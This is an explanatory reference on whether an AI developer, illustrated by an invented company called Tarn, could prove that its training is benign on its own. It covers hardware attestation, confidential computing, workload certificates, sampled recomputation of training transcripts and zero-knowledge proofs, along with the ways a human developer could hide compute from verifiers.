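# Voluntary hardware attestation and workload verification as one-sided proof of benign AI training

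## What would a developer be proving, and to whom?

Hardware attestation and workload verification let the owner of a large stock of AI chips give outsiders evidence about what those chips have been computing. Researchers designed most of these methods for treaties in which two or more states accept a limit on AI work and want to check on each other. A developer could also use them alone by switching on the security features its chips already have, keeping records, letting an auditor in, and showing the results to competitors or foreign governments that have promised nothing in return. Whether those rivals would have good reason to believe the developer depends first on exactly what it claims.

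To train a model, a developer starts with a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The developer feeds the program text, images or practice problems, and the chips adjust the weights after each batch so that the outputs improve a little. Training a frontier model takes months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts computing as large-scale when it occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, and notes that frontier development was already near hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. The result of training is a file of weights. The same chips, or others, can then load the file and use it to answer users' questions, which is called inference.

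Training a coding assistant and training a tool for breaking into power grids involve much the same arithmetic on the same machines, so the hardware doesn't show whether the work is harmless or dangerous. A single run may even teach a general model both skills. Outsiders see buildings, power lines and spending. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that satellites and spies can reveal this broad picture, but do not give a state reliable, continuing access to the details of what a rival's data centres compute.

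A rival that cannot tell whether a developer's training is benign may assume the worst and speed up. Baker and colleagues describe lawmakers in both the United States and China backing away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind the other country. The rival may also threaten sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state is in danger when a rival nears overwhelming AI power, whether or not the rival keeps control of the system. They therefore expect the threatened state to disable the project, first by covert hacking that spoils the training, then by open cyberattacks on power and cooling, and as a last resort by bombing. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might mistake a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot for a bid for dominance,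 so they want states to accept inspection and other transparency measures, which would spare ordinary services. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more doubtful about the standoff, arguing that it stays stable only while rivals can see well into each other's projects, and that this visibility could fade. If these forecasts of how states would behave are even roughly right, a developer with innocent data centres has a selfish reason to show what is in them.

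### Some vocabulary, and a signed fingerprint

The prover is the party that offers the evidence, and the verifier is the party that decides whether to believe it. Both terms come from computer security, and neither implies honesty, since a prover may be trying to prove something false.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Under SHA-256, a widely used method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Hashes are the same length whatever the size of the file, and SHA-256 is designed so that nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to the file, or find two files with the same hash. A digital signature ties a hash to its sender, who signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that hash.

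Suppose that on 1 March a developer hashes its training code, signs the resulting string and posts it where rivals can save a copy. In September it gives the code to an auditor, who hashes it and gets the same string. The auditor now knows that the developer had this exact code on 1 March. The rivals, who saw only the string, have learned nothing about the code. Cryptographers call this a commitment. But the auditor has no evidence that any chip ever ran the code, so the developer could have hashed something harmless and trained with something else.

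Attestation is meant to fill that gap. The hardware uses a key installed by the chip's maker to sign a statement of what the device is and what software it has loaded. Confidential computing builds on attestation by sealing a program and its data inside a protected part of the processor, where even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter them. A verifier can then run secret test questions on a prover's secret weights. Both parties read the testing program in advance, and only the result is released. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that such features already allow some forms of verification but are unlikely to keep secrets from every state-level attacker.

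### Four questions for a company with two data centres

Developers could use these tools to make very different claims. Amodo, a hardware firm that is building verification equipment, gives three examples in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*: that certain chips run only inference, that they are running a particular model that has passed certain tests, and that training is following agreed code and data. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) says it is arguably harder to check that training stays within a limit, such as a ceiling on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), than to check that chips only run inference with permitted models. A developer that wants to reassure others while it keeps training has to attempt the harder check.

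Baker and colleagues break that job into four subgoals. To illustrate them, suppose an invented company, Tarn, has 20,000 chips in Ohio and 10,000 in Finland. Tarn announces that from January to April the Ohio site trained one model, Tarn-3, using no more than a stated number of operations and no data on dangerous pathogens. It also says that the Finnish site only served customers.

- Subgoal 1.A: are the declared models and outputs what Tarn says they are? The verifier wants to know whether the Ohio chips really produced Tarn-3 from the declared code and data, and whether the answers that customers got from Finland really came from the model that Tarn named.
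- Subgoal 1.B: do they have the required properties? A truthful declaration can still describe a breach. The data that Tarn honestly lists might include pathogen sequences, or Tarn-3 might do well on a test of dangerous skills.
- Subgoal 2.A: do the declared jobs account for all the large-scale work that the two known sites did?
- Subgoal 2.B: is there anything else? Tarn might have a third site, a scattered stock of chips that work together, or a hall on the Ohio campus that it left off the inventory.

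2.A matters because Tarn could have described Tarn-3 with perfect accuracy and still have trained a second model at the same time. Over 120 days, 20,000 chips supply 57.6 million chip-hours. If Tarn can document 50 million of them, 7.6 million, or about 13 percent, are missing. Repairs and idle time might explain the gap, but so would about 2,600 chips running for the whole four months, which is a large-scale job by Baker and colleagues' definition.

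Strong evidence on one subgoal does not make up for weak evidence on another. A prover that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to get caught, so Baker and colleagues treat the whole scheme as roughly as strong as its weakest part. If Tarn's evidence would expose a false account of the Ohio run 95 times in 100, but a secret third site only 20 times in 100, a suspicious rival should assume a 20 in 100 chance of detection. Baker and colleagues admit that this is a simplification, because a cheat could also split one forbidden job evenly between unexplained Ohio hours and a hidden site, keeping each half under the threshold. They propose setting a lower threshold for each subgoal than for the whole goal.

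The claim "Tarn-3 came from this code and this data, and neither contains anything forbidden" is about one run, so it needs only subgoals 1.A and 1.B. The claim "Tarn is not training anything dangerous" is about everything Tarn did, so it needs all four. A nervous rival wants to hear the second claim, but the first is much easier to support. The trouble with one-sided proof begins with that mismatch, and it is worst at 2.B, because Tarn cannot show that there is no third site by opening up the two that everyone knows about. Subgoal 1.B is difficult too, because it requires technical rules that capture what policymakers actually worry about, and Baker and colleagues regard finding such rules as an open problem. A verifier may be able to check a ceiling on operations, but that ceiling is only a proxy for danger.

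Tarn is also simpler than real developers because it owns its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Those providers would then hold much of the evidence for 2.A, so a developer that rents its chips would need their cooperation even if no rival takes part.

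### A competitor, a rival state and the public

Tarn's competitor wants to know whether it can slow down, or move chips from building stronger models to safety work, without falling behind. It probably buys from the same few chip designers as Tarn, so it may put some trust in a signature that depends on the designer's key. It would still have to trust that the list of chips is complete and that whoever examined the records did so properly. It could not examine the records itself, because the code, data and weights behind Tarn's claims are what a competitor would most like to copy. It can get a narrow result, such as a pass or a fail, and some assurance about how that result was produced.

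A rival state starts with less trust. To accept a statement signed by an American-designed chip, Beijing would have to trust a company subject to American law, and Washington would have the same objection to a Chinese chip. Inspecting the chip would not resolve this. Harack and colleagues call it infeasible to verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip, since the techniques that might do so would destroy it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board therefore asks for multilateral audits of hardware and software, to build confidence that neither contains a secret backdoor. Some experts it cites think verification hardware for use between states could be developed in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. A state can, however, use satellites and intelligence services, which a company lacks, to check a developer's declarations.

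Openness towards a hostile state also carries risk, because a list of data centres can serve as a list of targets. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* raises the possibility that adversaries will take more interest in such sites as a way to harm rivals. Baker and colleagues think the risk is bearable, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But that disclosure was mutual, whereas a lone developer would receive no such information in return.

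The public has to rely on an auditor to check a developer's claims. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute and that third-party auditors check the reports. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a sample disclosure in which 64 percent of compute goes to research on more capable models, 19 percent to serving customers and 4 percent to other research. Both pieces come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants companies to slow down. Their proposal is the closest to something a company could adopt by itself. Like Baker and colleagues' verifier, Lifland's auditors must check that the compute they can see matches the claim and that no other compute is hidden from them. Readers have to trust the auditor's independence,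 skill and access. They also have to trust the categories, because a company has some freedom in deciding which experiments count as safety research. How much an auditor can verify without unrestricted access to the weights and the building is still a research question. More than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss it in May 2026, according to FAR.AI's recap, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

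An auditor who satisfies the public might also satisfy a domestic competitor, but a foreign government has little reason to accept an auditor that the developer chose and pays.

### Acting alone, without a treaty

Harack and colleagues use "unilateral verification" for a verifier that acts alone, with satellites or spies and without the other side's help, whereas in one-sided adoption the prover acts alone. Their main proposals fit neither case because they require both parties' cooperation on mutual inspection of the hardware, continuous monitoring of it afterwards, and a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, where the sensitive checks can run. Tarn can publish commitments and turn on confidential computing by itself, but it cannot build a jointly guarded data centre alone, and a rival would have no reason to regard one that Tarn built as neutral.

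A treaty also settles things that the technology leaves open. It defines what counts as a violation, whereas a volunteer picks its own limit and may pick one it was never going to reach. A treaty can also force disclosure. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a hypothetical agreement that requires data centres to hand over logs of their use. A treaty can also give the verifier ways to respond to ambiguous evidence. Baker and colleagues list a series of steps, from a request for clarification through focused investigations to a temporary halt of the chips in question. If Tarn's unexplained 13 percent were discovered under a treaty, the verifier could demand an answer, which a rival reading Tarn's voluntary report could not.

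Refusal also means different things in the two settings. Baker and colleagues note that under an agreement, a verifier can presume that a party which stops cooperating is hiding a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. A volunteer can stop at any time for ordinary reasons such as cost, so its rivals would learn much less if it did.

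## What does a chip's signed report say?

Tarn could produce one kind of evidence almost at once, because recent AI chips can sign reports about themselves and businesses already rely on these reports. NVIDIA, the dominant designer of AI chips, recommends them to AI companies whose customers want to run a secret model on their own premises. The AI company ships the model's weights in encrypted form, and a key server unlocks them only after a signed report shows that the customer's machine is genuine, has unaltered software and is running in a sealed mode. Engineers call this exchange remote attestation. Tarn would use it to give an outsider evidence about its own conduct.

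### From power-on to signature

An AI server has a central processor (CPU), which runs the operating system and ordinary programs, and graphics processors (GPUs), often eight of them, which do the heavy arithmetic. A verifier needs a report from both, since a training program starts on the CPU and does most of its computation on the GPUs. On the CPU, security features from Intel or AMD create a confidential virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system and encrypts its memory to keep whoever runs the hardware from reading it. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends this protection to the GPU. A protected area of this kind is called a trusted execution environment (TEE).

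*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains most of the process, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains the GPU's part.

1. The maker installs a key. NVIDIA fuses a secret signing key into each GPU at manufacture, where no software can read it, and Intel and AMD do much the same with their CPUs. The maker also issues certificates, which are signed statements that a given key belongs to one of its genuine chips.
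2. The machine starts in stages. A small program built permanently into the chip loads the firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, and the bootloader loads the operating system. With secure boot switched on, a stage runs only if it carries a valid signature.
3. The hardware measures each stage, which means that it takes a hash of the code before the code runs. It joins that hash to the value already in a special register and hashes the pair: new value = hash(old value, hash of this stage). Software cannot wind the register back without a restart, so the final value depends on every stage and on their order.
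4. The verifier sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before. The signed report must include this number, so Tarn cannot answer with a report that it saved last month.
5. The CPU and the GPU each sign a report. The CPU's report contains the measurements of the virtual machine, and the GPU's contains its identity, firmware measurements and settings. Software inside the virtual machine collects the GPU's report and sends the two together.
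6. The verifier follows the certificates from each signature back to the maker's root key, checks the random number, and compares the measurements with a list of known-good values. NVIDIA runs an online service that does this.

According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted link to the CPU only after this chain of certificates passes verification. The key server can then send whatever secrets the job needs. NVIDIA says the whole handshake typically happens once, at startup.

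Secure boot keeps unapproved software from running, while measurement records whatever ran, and the verifier needs outside knowledge to judge that record. NVIDIA can publish known-good values for its own firmware, but only Tarn can supply the expected hash of its training program, and the verifier then has to find out what that program does.

### What the verifier learns

If every check passes, a verifier that trusts the makers knows that the devices are genuine and that the sealed mode was on, and it knows which firmware and software they started with. It can reject a machine whose firmware has a known flaw. It can also be fairly sure that nobody outside the seal was reading or changing the job in memory, provided nobody has stolen a maker's key or broken the seal.

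The hash of Tarn's program identifies the program without describing it. To learn what the program does, an auditor has to read the source code, rebuild the program from it and confirm that the copy has the same hash. Gloria Z notes that exactly reproducible builds are not yet the norm, because small details vary from one build to the next, and that closed AI software makes them harder to achieve. A matching hash still doesn't show that the model is harmless, because training code is usually general and the same program could produce a harmless model or a dangerous one, depending on the data. NVIDIA's guarantee excludes the security of networks and storage outside the sealed hardware, where the data sits before training, and NVIDIA tells customers that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself."

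The measurement may also miss something important. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized this problem when it audited WhatsApp's design for private AI processing. If the hardware never hashes a setting that changes how a program behaves, an operator can alter the behaviour while the report stays the same. A launch measurement also covers only the software as it was at launch. If the operating system has a flaw, someone may be able to change the software afterwards.

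The report also doesn't cover other jobs. Gloria Z points out that the software managing a machine could start a second virtual machine beside the attested one, with a different model and no monitoring, and neither virtual machine would contain any trace of the other. If a data centre had 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and its owner diverted 1 percent of the total, the diverted share would reach 10^24 operations in about 116 days. That is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At Tarn's Ohio site, with 20,000 chips of that speed, it would take about 58 days. NVIDIA's documentation for one type of installation makes this harder, because it requires every GPU on a machine to be in confidential mode and assigned to a single virtual machine. But the report still contains nothing about what those GPUs did before the virtual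 machine started, or about other machines in the data centre.

Much of this follows from the purpose of confidential computing, which NVIDIA sells to protect customers from whoever runs the hardware they use. Tarn is both the customer and the operator, and the rival distrusts Tarn. The mode that NVIDIA recommends to AI labs with dedicated machines shuts out the owner of the infrastructure, but the tenant's own host software and administrators "remain trusted". A rival that accepted a report in this mode would be trusting the people whose claims it wanted to check. NVIDIA's other modes would suit Tarn's purpose better because they isolate the job from the host's software, inside a virtual machine or a container.

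### Certificates for finished models

A machine's report contains nothing about Tarn-3 itself. To link the two, Tarn would need a workload certificate, which ties a finished set of weights to the code and data that produced it. Aguirre and Millet (2024) explain in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that an auditor can't simply train the model again and compare the results, because identical code and data can yield different weights each time and repeating a large run is very expensive. Rerunning small samples avoids some of that difficulty, but a certificate instead records the link during training.

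Aguirre and Millet describe AICert, an open-source tool. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, built it with the start-up Mithril Security. AICert relies on the Trusted Platform Module, a security component found in most servers. As the machine boots, the module records hashes of the firmware, the bootloader and critical system files. The tool then adds hashes of the training instructions, the training data and the resulting weights, and the module signs the whole set.

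For Tarn-3, such a certificate would consist of four signed strings, one each for the machine's software, the training code, the data and the weights. An auditor with the files could check the strings like any other commitment, and would catch Tarn if it later swapped in a cleaner dataset.

The hash establishes which data went into training, but an auditor must still examine the data to find out what it contains. Aguirre and Millet therefore go too far when they say that a verifier could use the certificate to confirm that training included no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off). They themselves list poisoned models and datasets among the problems that AICert does not address.

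The tool is also a small demonstration, far from certifying a four-month run on 20,000 chips. It certified only fine-tuning, which is a short round of extra training on an existing model. It ran only on Microsoft's Azure cloud, needed data that was publicly available online, and had not had a third-party audit. Connecting it to Azure's confidential GPUs was still future work. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* noted that AICert was still under development in August 2025 and warned against using it in production.

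A better tool of the same kind would still let Tarn choose which runs to certify. Baker and colleagues propose to remove that choice by having AI chips log traces of their own activity, which a verifier could analyse confidentially. Their design uses secure boot as well as confidential computing. If a chip will start only with approved system software, and that software always keeps the log, the owner cannot run a job without logging it.

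Baker and colleagues think that features inside the chip could eventually leave smaller margins of error than the other methods they survey. They also list problems that were unsolved at the time. System software that can read all of a chip's memory would still have to work out which program was running and where the model and data were, and the owner might have disguised all three. Chip designers would have to adopt better security components, and some existing chips might need replacing.

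Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a related mechanism, a tamper-resistant counter of the operations a chip performs. By the same estimate, it would take another four years for enough chips to have the counter. NVIDIA's H100 already contains counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against a determined cheat because firmware can access them.

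Tarn could not install a compulsory log without the chipmaker's help, because the chipmaker would have to change the system software that its chips accept.

### A test between two parties with secrets

Sealed machines are closer to practical use for the narrower job of testing an existing model. In a pilot by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, Anthropic acted as the developer with secret weights and the Institute as the evaluator with secret questions. Secrecy protects both sides, because a developer that sees the questions can train its model to pass, and an evaluator that receives the weights could leak them.

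*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test that used files from two sides. Each side first released a fake version of its file, with the same format but invented contents, and a researcher used the fakes to write the testing program. Both sides read and signed the program. A sealed machine in Microsoft's cloud, which combined AMD's CPU security with an NVIDIA H100, then proved its state to attestation services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA. The two sides sent the machine their real files over encrypted channels, it ran the test, and only the researcher who had started the test received the result. The machine then deleted the remaining data and shut down.

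The "real" files were stand-ins too. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the questions were five rows of a public biology dataset. With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files and computing took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and most of the rest was spent agreeing on what to run. The pilot showed that two organisations could approve a joint program and have a sealed machine run it, but it did not hide the model's architecture. Trask and colleagues also warned that, in larger clusters, the timing of messages between GPUs might leak information about the model.

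Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, wrote that the same approach could be applied at scale today. Five questions put to GPT-2 were weak evidence for that claim, but a later trial has made it more plausible. In August 2026, Google DeepMind let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary model, with prompts that the company could not see. The benchmarking group MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied the prompts, and the institute and the auditing organisation AVERI ran the tests. The non-profit OpenMined conceded in its announcement, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that the 2024 pilot had missed the central goal of protecting files that were actually confidential. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that the test ran in Google's own cloud. The evaluators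 therefore depended on the sealed hardware to keep their prompts from Google.

An evaluator can trust this arrangement with commercial secrets more easily than a hostile state can. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for work of low to medium sensitivity. But Harack and the UN Scientific Advisory Board both doubt that it would withstand a determined great power, since its designers did not build it for that.

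The method gives Tarn evidence on subgoal 1.B, whether a declared model has the required properties. Tarn could show that a particular file of weights got a particular score on unseen questions. It would need other evidence, such as a workload certificate, to show that the file came from the Ohio run.

### From one GPU to seventy-two

A sealed test of a small model can run on a single GPU. Frontier training spreads one job over thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results, so the seal also has to cover the links between them.

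Confidential computing can now handle work on several GPUs, so the objection that it cannot is out of date. NVIDIA's basic confidential mode for the H100 covered one GPU at a time. A later mode placed eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them inside one confidential virtual machine, with attestation for both, but left traffic on the fast links between them unencrypted. The next generation, Blackwell, also began with one GPU per virtual machine, according to NVIDIA's release notes for an earlier version of its software. By July 2026, NVIDIA's documentation covered up to eight Blackwell GPUs together, with encrypted links. Its newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, treats a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as one security domain, and NVIDIA (2026) announced on 31 May that the Vera Rubin platform was ramping up to full production.

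A broader objection, that it does not suit large-scale training, is stronger. Tarn's 20,000 Ohio chips would fill 278 of the new racks, or 2,500 of the older eight-GPU machines, each with its own seal and reports. Traffic between Blackwell machines is a particular problem. Training clusters normally let the network card read and write GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks this, so data must pass through the CPU at both ends, over an encrypted channel that carried about 10 gigabytes a second in their tests. They did not measure how much this slows a job that spans several machines. They expect a newer hardware standard to restore the direct route once GPUs and network cards both support it.

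Someone would also have to combine these reports into a single account of the site. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes doing this by linking the attestations of individual devices with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders could check. Aarne describes the existing tools as a patchwork that still needs research and, above all, common standards.

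Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, measured how much sealed training slows a single machine by training models on eight Blackwell GPUs with confidential mode on and then off. For a model with 41 billion weights, a training step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13 percent longer. The slowdown was 11 percent for a model of a different design, and it rose to 24 percent when they used a less precise number format that speeds up the arithmetic. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs caused all of the slowdown. If a slowdown of 10 to 13 percent held across Ohio, Tarn's 120-day run would take 12 to 16 days longer, but the slow route between machines makes a larger slowdown likely. Tarn's engineers would also lose the GPU profiling tools they use to find bottlenecks, because confidential mode disables those tools to prevent leaks.

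Sealing can reduce throughput much less when the chips are serving customers, although the published figures vary widely. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 1 to 3 percent on well-configured systems and 30 to 40 percent with standard software. In NVIDIA's tests of one large model on a Blackwell system, throughput fell by 1 to 7.5 percent. On the same type of system, Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found a loss of 13 to 27 percent, even though the GPU's arithmetic ran at almost full speed. They attribute the loss to the connection between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 17.7 and 21.1 percent for two models. With Blackwell chips and well-tuned software, Tarn could probably seal its Finnish site and lose a few percent of the site's output. Sealing the Ohio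 site, which worries Tarn's rivals more, would cause a larger loss, but how much larger is hard to predict.

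## Can a training run be proved without handing over the model?

With sealed hardware, a rival has to trust the company that made the chip. Recomputation relies less on that trust. Tarn keeps detailed records of the Ohio run, and an outsider repeats small parts of it on other machines to check that the results match. But the outsider needs Tarn's data, code and weights to do this, and those are the secrets Tarn most wants to protect. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this problem by showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, but such proofs do not yet work for training at Tarn's scale.

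### The training transcript

In 2023, when hardly anyone had worked on the problem, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described how a government could check a large training run from its records. (Chinchilla is a language model.) The developer keeps a transcript of the run, which contains:

- the code and settings, including the random seed that fixes every chance choice in the program
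- the training data, in the order of use
- a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals.

The developer hashes all of this and at first gives the verifier only the hashes. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, someone loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on the data listed for that stretch, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Nobody has to repeat the full four months, because a rerun can start from any checkpoint. AICert's workload certificate covers only the inputs and the final weights, so it does not allow this kind of partial rerun.

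Shavit took the check from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues had proposed in 2021 to settle who owns a model. They reasoned that only the real trainer would have the model's training history. Later papers showed that a cheater could forge these early proofs.

Shavit therefore set a harder standard, called proof-of-training-transcript. Proof-of-learning has to stop a thief who holds the finished model but not its history, whereas a developer like Tarn knows the true history and might spend more on a forgery than on the original run. Under the new standard, the verifier must almost always accept a true transcript, be able to check it with little computing, and be able to say how much computing a convincing forgery would take. Shavit left open how to achieve this but suggested some steps. The developer could commit to its data and settings before training starts, and could generate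 the initial weights from a short published seed, which would rule out starting from an undeclared model. Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. Committing to data in advance is awkward for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data during training.

Even a perfect transcript shows only that the declared data and code produce the declared weights, not that the Ohio chips spent their time on that job. Shavit proposed that each chip's firmware log a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments, so that an inspector could match the hashes to the transcript. Tarn cannot add such a log by itself, so it would need another independent record, such as one from network taps, before the transcript could be evidence on subgoal 2.A.

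Engineers have built parts of this since 2023. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* presents a system for checking training or inference jobs that customers run on somebody else's computers. This is easier because the customer chose the job, whereas Tarn's rival may not see the job. David (in Somerville) (2026) concluded on 1 December, in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, that the technical tools were not ready to deploy for an agreement between hostile states.

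### How many segments are enough?

Suppose that a share f of the segments is false and that the verifier reruns k segments, chosen at random. Each one is genuine with probability 1 − f, and all of them are genuine with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If the verifier reruns k = 300 segments, it has about a 95 percent chance of catching a developer that falsified 1 percent of its segments, but only a 26 percent chance if the developer falsified 0.1 percent. Raising that 26 percent to 95 percent would require rerunning about 3,000 segments. The total number of segments hardly matters, so a sample of 300 works about as well for a year-long run as for a month-long one.

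If Tarn saves a checkpoint every ten minutes, its 120-day run has 17,280 segments. Suppose it secretly spent some of that time training another model and invented the missing records. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, the Ohio site can perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in 120 days. A hidden job of 10^24 operations, the strict treaty threshold mentioned earlier, would take about 0.5 percent of that time. Checking a random sample of 300 segments would expose it with a probability of 77 percent, and checking 620 would raise that to 95 percent. Shorter jobs are harder to catch. If only ten segments were false, equal to 100 minutes of work by 20,000 chips, a sample of 300 would miss them all with a probability of about 84 percent.

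Rerunning 300 of these segments takes 1.7 percent as much computing as the original run, and rerunning 620 takes 3.6 percent. Tarn could shorten each rerun by saving checkpoints more often, but it would have to store more of them. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights fills 810 gigabytes, so 17,280 of them fill 14 petabytes. The true figure would be higher, because an exact restart also needs the optimiser's state, the running information that the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights.

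The formula assumes that the verifier chooses segments at random after Tarn has committed to its records, and that a rerun always exposes a false segment. If a rerun missed half of the false segments, the 95 percent in the first example would fall to 78 percent.

A modest chance of detection may still be enough to deter cheating. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a design for rival states, borrows the idea of a covert adversary from cryptography. Such an adversary cheats only if it expects to stay hidden, so the verifier can deter it by making the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for getting caught, larger than the expected gain. A treaty can set that penalty, but if Tarn volunteers, its rivals and customers decide what the penalty is.

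Shavit applied similar arithmetic to physical inspections of chips, assuming the chips keep the random log described above. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 2.6 × 10^24 operations within 30 days of its end. For a run about 50 times larger, they would need to examine only 60 chips a year. Sampling therefore suits limits on the largest runs much better than strict limits on small ones.

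### Why two honest runs disagree

The same code and data can produce different weights each time because computers round numbers, and the order of the arithmetic affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps four digits rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 0.4s together first, the total is 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors and often combines the partial results in whatever order they arrive. The differences are tiny, but each training step starts from the result of the last one, so the weights from two honest runs gradually diverge.

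One remedy is to accept small differences. In proof-of-learning, the verifier measures the distance between the recomputed weights and the recorded ones, and passes the segment if the distance is below a set tolerance. An ordinary hash can't be used for this comparison. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a fingerprint that stays similar when the underlying numbers are similar. It fingerprints a model's internal calculations while the model answers a question, to detect whether somebody has altered the model. Any tolerance is hard to set, because one loose enough to pass honest developers can also give a dishonest developer room to hide changes. Training makes this harder because the differences that arise in honest runs grow with the length of the segment.

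The other remedy is to force the GPUs to add in a fixed order, so that an honest rerun matches exactly. Engineers disagree about how much this slows the work. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang put the slowdown at 1.6 to 8.2 percent for training a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s. The same slowdown would add two to ten days to Tarn's 120. For inference, a comment on *can governments quickly and cheaply slow ai training* cites the technical report on DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese model, which describes exactly repeatable answers with "minimal performance overhead".

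The pessimists reply that every part of the system has to repeat exactly. A single library, piece of custom GPU code or part of the data pipeline that behaves differently will break the repetition, and so may a routine software update. Inference is also easier to repeat than training, because every answer starts from the same fixed weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues supply some of the evidence for this side. Exact repetition slows the backward pass through the model's attention layers, one of the most compute-intensive parts of training, by 23 to 82 percent, and the slowdown grows with the length of the text. Many large runs also split individual layers across several GPUs, and forcing a fixed order there cuts the bandwidth between them by 64 to 89 percent unless somebody writes new software to avoid this. The low figures are believable for the set-ups that produced them, but a test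 on eight GPUs is weak evidence about a run on 20,000.

Even with a fixed order, a mismatch does not prove cheating. *A system overview* points out that a cosmic ray could have flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software could have mishandled an unusual case. A cheat who can always blame a fault will not be deterred, but treating every fault as a violation would make the agreement collapse. The draft therefore recommends that the two sides study typical false alarms in advance and agree on how far an investigation may go. Tarn has nobody to agree this with, and it publishes evidence that anyone can test, so a hostile rival could present an ordinary hardware fault as proof of guilt.

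### Where could the rerun take place?

Shavit proposes doing the recomputation on a trusted cluster, so that Tarn doesn't have to give its weights to an adversary. The cluster is a small set of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. Tarn brings the real files to the cluster, which checks them against the published hashes, reruns the chosen segments and releases only the result. The same cluster could search the data for forbidden material or test the finished model.

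Shavit admits that such a cluster may be hard to maintain. *A system overview* describes a design that aims to avoid shared chips. Several independently built machines repeat the work and check one another inside a guarded facility, and confidential data never leaves the facility, even in encrypted form. If no rival will supply equipment and guards, Tarn could ask an auditor to rerun the work, perhaps on a sealed machine of the kind Google DeepMind used for its outside tests. The rival would then have to trust the auditor, the chipmaker or both.

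Shavit suggested that companies acting alone could publish hashed transcripts of their large runs and help other companies verify them. This would show that the method works and might start an industry standard, but Shavit said it would not rule out undisclosed models.

### Proofs that hide the numbers

A zero-knowledge proof lets the prover do all the work on its own machines. In the version that AI researchers mostly use, the zk-SNARK, the verifier receives a short file and checks it with ordinary software. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, list the properties that it needs:

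- Completeness: an honest prover can always produce a proof that the verifier accepts. (In the rest of this reference, completeness means that the declared jobs are all the jobs there are.)
- Soundness: a prover with a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing more about the secret inputs.
- Succinctness: checking the proof takes far less work than the original calculation.

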